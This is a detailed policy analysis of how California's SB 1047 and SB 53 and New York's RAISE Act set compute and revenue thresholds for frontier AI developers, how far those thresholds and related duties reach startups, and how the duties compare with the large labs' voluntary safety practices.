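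A company that adapted someone else's covered model became a developer under SB 1047 only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that compute. The original developer kept some responsibility for "derivatives", a list of modified copies. Oddly, the list included copies fine-tuned with less compute only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap mattered more to the original developer than to a startup that fine-tuned the copy, because the bill did not cover the startup on any reading.

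A "person" in SB 1047 could be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental organization. Yacine Jernite was therefore right to worry that the bill could cover philanthropies and coalitions of researchers, but probably wrong about public bodies. A coalition would still have needed to spend $100 million on one training run to be covered. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

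### How SB 53's line moved

In early July 2025, SB 53 still covered anyone who had trained or started to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing. At that hearing, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, more than $100 million in yearly revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal nine days before the hearing.

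The amendments of 5 September raised the figure to $500 million. In its second analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Another of these changes required covered companies to account only for foundation models above 10^26 operations, rather than for all their foundation models. This helped the largest labs most, because they have the most models below that threshold.

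The September text also extended the bill to smaller frontier developers. After the July hearing, a frontier developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties. The new text divided developers into two tiers and gave every frontier developer a short list of duties, whatever its revenue. This lightened the duties of a company earning $300 million, which had previously faced the full set, but added duties for one earning $50 million. Amodei presented the revenue exemption as protection for startups, but the smallest frontier developers were better off under the July wording.

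The higher threshold did not exempt Anthropic, whose revenue was well over $500 million in 2025, the calendar year that counted when the law took effect.

### New York's two tests

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a clause that seems likely to catch startups. It defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one that a developer made from such a model by knowledge distillation at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, until the smaller one has similar abilities.

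But the duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A startup that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model itself, though it would have needed 17 such projects to become a large developer. Anyone who had trained a frontier model from scratch met the $100 million condition automatically, so the distillation clause mainly covered the smaller, cheaper models that big labs distill from their own large ones. A company could also become a large developer by buying all the rights to a frontier model.

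The chapter amendment replaced all of this with SB 53's definitions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as narrowing the group of developers with the heavier obligations. New York's act still differs from California's in exempting accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express geographic limit.

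### Five companies under every version

The table shows what the changes meant in practice for five companies, real or imaginary. The lab in the third row has raised billions and has just spent more than $100 million on a training run above 10^26 operations, but it sells almost nothing yet.

| Company | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, after 16 July | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 as enacted and RAISE Act as amended |
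|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup using another firm's model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Startup fine-tuning an open-weight model for $5 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Well-funded lab with little revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Lighter duties |
| Rich company whose largest model is below the line | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
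| OpenAI, once it has trained a model above the line | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Heavier duties |

Most AI startups build on another firm's model. No version of the bills gave them any duties, because every version attached the duties to training. The sponsors were right that the bills did not directly cover most startups, but that does not settle whether the bills could raise their costs indirectly.

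On the most natural reading of SB 53, the fine-tuning startup is exempt. Suppose it starts from an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The enacted text, on AGORA, counts the original training run along with later fine-tuning, so the startup's version is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. New York's amended definitions have the same wording.

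The main difference between the bills is how they treat a well-funded lab with no revenue, the kind of company that might one day compete with OpenAI. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act treated such a lab the same as an incumbent, because their thresholds counted a developer's spending but not its revenue. A new lab would have faced the full list of duties before its first sale. The critics' argument about fixed compliance costs applied to these labs, but it had limited force because a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run can also afford lawyers.

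Under the current laws, the same lab has light duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53 for violations, because the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

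New York's penalty has the same limit. The attorney general can seek it only where a large frontier developer has broken the rules, according to the amendment text published by the New York State Senate. A separate section adds a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. That fine applies to "any person" who runs a "large frontier model", a term missing from the act's definitions. But only large frontier developers have to file, so smaller developers should not face the fine.

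Under California's act, the only rule enforceable in court against smaller frontier developers bars retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. An employee who wins such a case can recover attorney's fees. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which could move a lab into the upper tier. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. The law firm Steptoe thinks this could include major investors. The statute doesn't define control, but a venture fund with a minority stake would not ordinarily have it, so Steptoe's reading seems too broad for most startups. It is more realistic for a lab in which a large technology company holds a dominant position. Elon Musk controls both the AI developer xAI and the social network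 X, so X's revenue would count toward xAI's total.

Every version of the bills exempts a company whose models fall below the compute threshold, however much the company earns. Meta was close to a real example. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train published models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a larger model, still in training at the time of the estimate, about 5.2 × 10^25. By these estimates, Meta, one of SB 1047's strongest opponents, had released no model that the bill would have covered, though it may have been planning larger training runs.

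### How many companies and models are above the lines

OpenAI is the standard example of a company the bills were meant to bind, and every version binds it once it trains a model above 10^26 operations. It is hard to say whether OpenAI had done so when legislators were debating SB 1047.

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models estimated at 10^25 operations or more. Only two have estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but that figure is speculative, with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. Several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

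Both models above the threshold came out in 2025. By these estimates, no company had publicly released a frontier model in the strict sense while SB 1047 was before the legislature in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were commercial incumbents and may have had larger undisclosed training runs, but the bill was aimed at what they would build next. The company that Epoch AI most confidently puts over the threshold is xAI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) classes xAI as a relative newcomer. SB 1047 would therefore have covered at least one company that was still catching up, as well as incumbents, although a newcomer able to pay for the largest training run on the list is not the small startup that opponents had in mind.

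The estimates are rough. When a developer keeps its compute secret, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's benchmark scores, and its tests of this method were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26, above the line. The count has also changed. In April 2025, a month before Claude Opus 4 came out, Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26, so Epoch AI must have revised at least one estimate since. In practice, the companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, using numbers that outsiders can't easily check.

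New York's amendment should make it clearer which companies are in the top tier. Every large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company's main owners, and the company pays a share of the program's running costs. The state will publish the list of filers, but the law is not yet in force, so there are no filings. California has no such register.

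If so few companies had crossed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would have made little difference at the time. The change can benefit companies that cross the compute threshold later, and their number will depend on how fast training runs grow.

Kumar and Manning tried to forecast this. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed supply forecast of 3.4 times, which got three quarters of the weight, and the 6.3 times a year at which training compute grew from 2017 to 2023. They also assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent to training those released in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as developers had from 2017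 to 2023. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one took about 90 percent of training compute.

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The number of new models crossing that line rises each year in the forecast. The count is worldwide, so it includes some models that neither state could regulate, and a single developer may account for several, so fewer companies than models would be above the line. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, which biases the count downward. Kumar and Manning also expected more developers to begin training models at the largest scale, and they warned that governments that underestimate this growth may "impose regulatory burdens on an excessive number of actors".

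This supports part of the critics' case, though they seldom argue it this way. They feared that officials would lower the thresholds, but a fixed compute threshold also covers more companies each year as the industry grows. The $500 million revenue threshold also loses some of its value to inflation, since neither law adjusts it. But in the two enacted laws, crossing the compute threshold alone triggers only the lighter duties. A newcomer that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish a short document, and the heavy duties begin in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million, when it is no longer a small company.

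### Newsom's objection that size is a poor measure of risk

People in the startup world feared that SB 1047's threshold would cover too many companies, while Newsom objected in his veto message that it missed small models that might be just as dangerous. He also found the bill too strict with large models because it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted.

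Addressing his first complaint would have strengthened the startups' complaint, because a law that covers small dangerous models also has to cover the small companies that make them.

There is decent evidence that compute thresholds miss important models. The committee's analyses of SB 53 gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold, and does not list R1 among its 33 models above 10^25. On those estimates, neither model meets the enacted law's definition of a frontier model.

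The expert group that Newsom commissioned after the veto agreed with him that training compute is a weak measure of risk, but drew a milder conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that compute has limited value as a predictor of risk because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold out of date, and developers were shifting compute from training models to running them. The report advised against using compute alone. If legislators used it at all, it might work best as a simple first filter to pick out developers for a closer look.

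The alternatives also have practical problems. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what legislators care about, but it is unclear which tests can be trusted. A model's impact on society can be measured only after release, when it is too late for a newly covered company to take the steps the law was meant to require during training.

Bommasani and colleagues were also wary of thresholds based on company size, which they called "generally undesirable". DeepSeek showed that a small organization can build a hugely influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by some measures, such as headcount, while a company-size threshold could cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. But they wrote that an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage new startups. SB 53's revenue threshold makes sense on those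 terms, as a judgment about who can bear the paperwork rather than whose model is dangerous. Because it applies only to companies already above the compute threshold, it doesn't cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI.

The legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and said that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is a candid reply to Newsom, but critics who expect the exemptions to shrink can quote it against the sponsors.

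Newsom then signed SB 53, which does less to meet his objection than the bill he had vetoed. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but covers only general-purpose foundation models, so it exempts specialized models of any size. SB 1047 covered any AI model that met its two tests. Newsom probably found the same gap in coverage easier to accept because SB 53 imposed lighter duties. That would suggest that scope mattered less to the veto than his message implied, but this is an inference from what he signed.

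### The yearly review of SB 53's definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and hear from academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also weigh whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

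The department can only recommend changes to the definition. Under the July text, the attorney general could have rewritten it by regulation, but only for "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, had turned out to pose a substantial risk, the attorney general would have had to report this to the legislature and could not have added them. The September amendments removed the power to rewrite the definition, so changing it now takes a new bill and the governor's signature. Jeffries's objection to SB 1047, that officials could move the threshold, therefore does not apply to SB 53.

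It is unclear which way the recommendations will go. Under the statute, the definitions should fit frontier models and well-resourced developers, which suggests raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would exempt companies that reach 10^26 operations years after the leaders did.

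The Assembly committee, however, gave a reason for the review that supports lowering the threshold. It wrote that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. But a lower threshold would cover companies behind the frontier, which the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening.

New York's reviews begin in 2028, a year after California's, when the office that runs the RAISE Act must start reporting every year and may suggest changes to the act. The office can add reporting requirements by rule, but the act gives it no express power over the thresholds. If California's legislature changes its thresholds and New York's does not, a developer could count as large in one state but not in the other.

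## Costs that could reach startups below the thresholds

A law can burden startups outside its scope. The developer of a model they build on may stop releasing it, add conditions to the license or raise its prices, and their cloud provider may ask for paperwork. Opponents of SB 1047 raised most of these possibilities in 2024, but the bill changed so often that year that an objection accurate in April could be wrong by August.

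### The spring 2024 drafts and cheaper models

The 16 April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute "in 2024".

As the Heritage Foundation pointed out, the second test would have covered cheaper models as training methods improved. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^24. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that training run would cost about $1.2 million, which many startups could afford.

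Much of this depended on the words "in 2024", which fixed the threshold at that year's level while models kept improving. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the words were left over from drafting, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. They were still in the bill two weeks later.

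The committee printed Wiener's response to worries about innovation. He said the bill applied only to developers of models "today costing in excess of $100 million dollars" and that the vast majority of startups would have "zero new duties". This fairly described the models of the time, but the bill's text did not guarantee it until 5 June, when the California Legislature struck out the similar-performance test and added the $100 million floor. The startups' objection was sound until that amendment removed its basis.

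The spring drafts did offer a way out for developers who trailed the leaders. Under the "limited duty exemption", a developer escaped most of the duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. To claim the exemption before training, the developer compared its planned model with another one. The planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than either of these:

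- a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities;
- a model that already had the exemption.

A startup whose cheap model came under the bill only because it performed so well could hardly use the first comparison, since its model would be better than nearly everything outside the bill's scope. It would have needed another developer, probably a larger lab, to have already claimed the exemption for a stronger model. In that case, the startup would have had to sign a certificate and perhaps pay a fee. Otherwise, it would have had to meet all the bill's duties before it could start training, including defending against state-level hackers.

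A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce went further than the Chamber of Progress's complaint about certifying before testing, calling the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22" that stopped developers from training frontier models at all. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill did not forbid training, but required a developer who could not rule out hazardous capabilities to put safeguards in place first. The committee was right about the text, and the April amendments made the determination that a model lacked such capabilities optional. But the committee also expected that most developers could not make this determination before training, so the exemption would have helped fewer of them than it seemed to.

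The Assembly's privacy committee found the exemption confusing too. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June proposed removing the exemption, so that everyone who trained a covered model would have to assess the risks. Not all supporters were pleased. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption was an excellent protection for harmless models and that critics had willfully misrepresented it. By the time the exemption was removed, the $100 million floor already protected small companies.

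The exemption certificates also carried the perjury penalty. In June 2024 Y Combinator asked founders to sign a letter warning that developers could go to jail. The crime was lying on an official form that only developers of covered models would sign. Under the April text, those developers could one day have included a Y Combinator company with a $1.2 million model. After 5 June, they were companies spending over $100 million on a single training run.

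### Who answered for a fine-tuned copy

Open-weight models raised a harder problem. The legislature had to decide who would be responsible under the bill for copies that other people had modified, and it changed its answer three times in four months.

| Draft of SB 1047 | How long a modified copy stayed the original developer's responsibility | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|
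| 16 April 2024 | Indefinitely | Every copy in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | Until someone fine-tuned it with over 25 percent of the original compute | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under open licenses |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Until fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations | Copies the developer controlled |
| Final, August | Until one company's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million | Copies the developer controlled |

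Under the April text, a covered model retrained with ten times the compute of the original run would still have been a derivative model. The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using a derivative to cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Jon Askonas's complaint that open-source developers would assume indefinite liability for other people's retraining fits this draft well. Mowshowitz, who wanted the bill to pass, called the lack of a compute cutoff the biggest issue with that version.

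The trade associations wrote that the March text "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". This was mostly wrong, because the main duties applied only to models that were not derivatives. But the April text's duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours had no such limit. It applied to "a developer", defined as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. A startup that fine-tuned a covered open-weight model for a few thousand dollars and sold the result could arguably have had to file those reports. A startup that only built an application on the model was explicitly exempt. The June text limited the reporting duty to the original developer before any covered model existed, so the gap never affected anyone.

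Replacing the percentage with a fixed number of operations also made the rule more favorable to companies like Meta as models grew. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two rules are close, since 25 percent is 2.5 × 10^25 and the fixed number was 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the percentage rule would have kept the original developer responsible until someone had spent 2.5 × 10^26 operations on fine-tuning, while the fixed rule ended that responsibility at 3 × 10^25.

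At 2024 prices, SB 1047's fine-tuning duties would not have fallen on small startups. They applied only to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which would lower the cost to $21 million. Both figures are more than twice the bill's $10 million spending floor. That floor would have started to matter once compute became two or three times cheaper, and it would have kept small fine-tuners exempt after that.

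Both the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* read the August text as imposing no duties on startups that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model. The *Guide* adds that the original developer remained responsible for these fine-tuned copies, which was clearly the intention despite a drafting gap for fine-tuning below that amount. The sponsors could honestly tell these startups that they had no duties under the bill, but this was because the bill imposed more duties on the developers that supplied their models.

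The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could carry this responsibility, because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures the committee cited, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the training data. Yet the developer had to vouch for its model against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee backed the bill, so its doubt is better evidence for the open-weight objection than most of what opponents published. Its remedy was to let a state agency adjust that threshold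 from 2027.

The same analysis partly supported the Chamber of Progress's complaint that the bill treated derivative models too leniently. The bill as drafted would have let a lab copy its own model onto different machines and call the copy an exempt derivative. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. This helped new labs that trained from scratch but gave developers of open-weight models no relief.

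### Would Meta have stopped releasing its models?

The objection to the "kill switch" got the most attention. Under the March version of SB 1047, a developer had to be able to stop a covered model and all its copies on all computers and storage devices. Nobody can do that for weights that strangers have downloaded, so the text, read literally, made it impossible to release a covered model's weights unless the model qualified for the exemption.

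The 5 June text excluded copies that people had obtained under a license open to everyone, in wording that the California Chamber of Commerce called "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The much simpler final text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". By August, then, the bill did not require a kill switch in open-weight models. If Meta had released a covered model and a startup had downloaded it to its own servers, Meta would have had to be able to switch off the copies on Meta's machines, but the startup's copy would have kept running. A startup that used the same model through the developer's online service could have lost access in a shutdown, but customers of any hosted service run that risk.

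The duty of care is a better reason to think that the bill would have hindered open-weight releases. The final text barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can do none of this and must rely on the tests it ran beforehand. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of comparably powerful models. Many of those developers kept their weights private and could promise safeguards that an open-weight developer could not.

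This argument has limits. The August text excluded harms that relied on information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the developer's release had not materially contributed. Careless developers could already be sued for negligence, as supporters noted in their summary. The bill would have let the attorney general sue as well, with a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation. On a $100 million run that is $10 million, which is small next to the damages that would follow a $500 million disaster. For a company that already took the risk of a negligence suit seriously, the bill would have changed its financial exposure only modestly. It would also have made the company publish its protocol and hire an auditor every year, and a prosecutor could have used both against it.

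Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Andreessen Horowitz made a similar point in its open letter. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* answered that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it was safe. That describes the bill accurately, but it doesn't show what Meta would have done. A company that gives a model away earns nothing directly from it, so even a modest legal risk might have deterred Meta from releasing one. But Meta also had a strong reason to exaggerate how the bill would change its own conduct.

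According to Epoch AI's estimates, Meta had released nothing above the threshold, so startups would have kept access to Llama 3.1 and its predecessors with no new liability. They could have lost access to some later, larger open-weight models, which seems to me a real but uncertain drawback.

Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, had less to fear for itself because hosting a model did not make a company a developer under either the April text or the June committee amendments. The April text excluded third-party machine-learning platforms from its definition of a developer. The June amendments dropped the definition's list of exclusions because it created loopholes, and defined a developer as whoever trained a covered model or fine-tuned one heavily enough.

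### Checks on customers of large computing clusters

SB 1047 also regulated the companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, what the compute was for and how the customer paid, and keep those records for seven years. The operator also had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources.

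The rules for computing clusters would have affected few startups. A startup renting one percent of the smallest cluster in scope would have needed more than three years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the final text also required the customer's compute to be worth over $100 million. The text set no time limit and did not restrict the rules to training, so a company serving millions of users from rented machines might eventually have qualified, but only after paying a very large cloud bill. The cluster operator would have faced any fines, which were $50,000 for a first violation.

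The spring version was broader. It had no dollar minimum, and because cheaper models could be covered, the amount of compute that triggered a check would have fallen over time. Operators also had to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which would include a startup running a downloaded one. Even so, the startup would have had to fill in some forms, mostly with details that a cloud company already has.

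A neighboring clause, removed by the August amendments, might have mattered more. It would have required operators of large clusters and developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination. Wiener presented this as a way to give small startups the same opportunities as larger players. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could favor their own partners. But the clause allowed free or discounted cluster access for public bodies, universities and noncommercial research, and did not mention startups, which often depend on free cloud credits. It is unclear whether startups could still have received those credits.

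### Terms passed down by contract

A law can also reach an exempt company through its suppliers' contracts. The April text would have required a developer releasing a covered model without an exemption to "provide reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models" to prevent critical harms. A startup that fine-tuned such a model would have found those requirements in its license, and the developer would have had good reason to make them strict because it was responsible for the outcome.

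The final text dropped that duty and would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Meta could not have made a startup agree to pay Meta's penalties as a condition of downloading a model. It could still have restricted how people used the model, as AI companies' licenses commonly do without any law requiring it.

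Salop and Scheffman's model suggests that labs would have had little reason to raise prices to recover fixed compliance costs. Any increase would also have been small. If a lab with $5 billion in revenue spent $10 million on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, a startup's $1,000 monthly bill would rise by $2.

### Growing into the law

Startups that are exempt today, and their investors, may still worry about losing the exemption. Under the spring drafts of SB 1047, a startup could have come into scope without growing, because better methods would have brought models that were cheap to train up to the 2024 performance bar. From June 2024, it would have come into scope only by spending enough on training, but the duties would then have applied all at once. Before its first covered training run, a lab would have needed a safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to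 shut the model down, and from 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit.

Of the ways these bills could impose costs on startups below the thresholds, only the prospect of having to comply later clearly survived into SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It is milder there because the heavier duties now apply only to labs with large revenues. Founders who hope to reach that size can expect to comply one day, but that seems unlikely to put off many investors.

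Neither law has the other provisions that could pass costs on to startups below the thresholds: a similar-performance test, a shutdown requirement, identity checks on cloud customers, or a rule that makes developers responsible for strangers' modified copies. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have discouraged open-weight releases in the same way as SB 1047. The chapter amendment removed that bar. A large developer that publishes weights must still follow its own safety framework, and a strict framework might lead it to hold a model back, but the developer writes the framework itself.

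## How far the obligations went beyond what large labs already did

Critics argued that the largest labs already did most of what the bills required, so the rules would cost them almost nothing. California's legislators agreed with much of that premise. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced on AGORA, they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing, using and publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. New York's legislators put nearly the same passage into the amended RAISE Act.

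Under SB 53's main reporting duty, anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a "transparency report" about it. Developers can include this report in a system card, the document on a model's abilities, tests and risks that many labs already publish at release.

### Voluntary practice before the laws

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but nobody had the power to enforce any of these promises.

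Three of the signers already had a framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three follow roughly the same rule, that if tests show a model has reached a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. These labs also let outsiders, such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Safety Institute, test some models before release. The labs decided whom to invite and how much access to give.

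Other large developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had not published a framework when SB 1047 passed in August 2024. The first three published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. xAI published an eight-page draft that applied only to unspecified future models, missed its own deadline for a final version, and released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It published the final framework that August, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. The French developer Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no published framework by then.

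The leading labs were inconsistent too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That month OpenAI also revised its framework, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. By the time SB 53 passed, almost every large American developer had a framework, but the frameworks varied a lot in quality and any company could rewrite its own at any time.

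### The duties side by side

The table compares what large labs already did with SB 1047's final text, SB 53 as enacted and the RAISE Act as amended. For the two enacted laws, it shows the duties of large frontier developers.

| Duty | Practice before the laws | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common among large labs by early 2025 | Yes, before training starts | Yes, on ten set topics | Yes, on the same topics, "in detail" |
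| Follow the framework | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, or pay up to $1 million | Yes, or pay up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Report on each new model | System cards, sometimes late or missing | Statement to the attorney general | Public report; a system card will do | Same as SB 53 |
| Involve outsiders | Some testing, by invitation | Yearly audit of the company | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as SB 53 |
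| Be able to shut models down | Possible for hosted models, with no formal duty | Yes, before training starts | No | No |
| Have an officer sign for compliance | No | Yearly, and after a first release | No | No |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | Promised at Seoul, on the lab's own judgment | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Only if its own framework provides for it | Only if its own framework provides for it |
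| Report incidents to the state | No | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report risks from internal use | Covered in some frameworks | Assess before use | Summaries to the state, normally quarterly | Same, on a schedule the state accepts |
| Protect whistleblowers | General employment law | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | Safety staff | No |
| Register and pay a fee | No | No | No | Yes |

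### What SB 1047 would have added

Of the three bills, SB 1047 imposed the most duties with no real precedent in what labs already did. The shutdown requirement was probably the easiest of these to meet, because a lab that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off. The bill also required the lab to have this capability before training began and to describe in detail when it would use it.

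The yearly audit was a bigger step because the auditor would have examined the company, while the outside testers whom labs invited had examined models. The full text on AGORA gave auditors access to unredacted material and required them to report on any failures to comply and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audits were due to start in 2026, but the state agency had until January 2027 to issue rules for them, so the first year's auditors might have had to decide for themselves what an adequate audit was.

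Developers also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance every year, and within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The signer had to estimate how serious the harms from the model could be, assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and describe how they had verified the company's compliance. No one takes this kind of personal responsibility for a system card, which is a company's account of its own tests, usually written by the people who ran them.

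SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised something similar. But those companies kept the right to choose their own thresholds, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found a company's judgment unreasonable. The bar also covered a lab's own use of a model for anything beyond training and evaluation. For example, a lab could not have used a model to work on the lab's software if doing so created an unreasonable risk.

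Existing practice could have favored incumbents most through the duty of reasonable care. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers, most of which the established labs would have written. A newcomer would then have been held to the practices of companies with large safety teams, and the standard would have risen whenever those companies improved. Under the bill, this comparison was relevant but not conclusive, and incumbents with weak protocols, possibly including Meta or xAI in 2025, would have faced it too.

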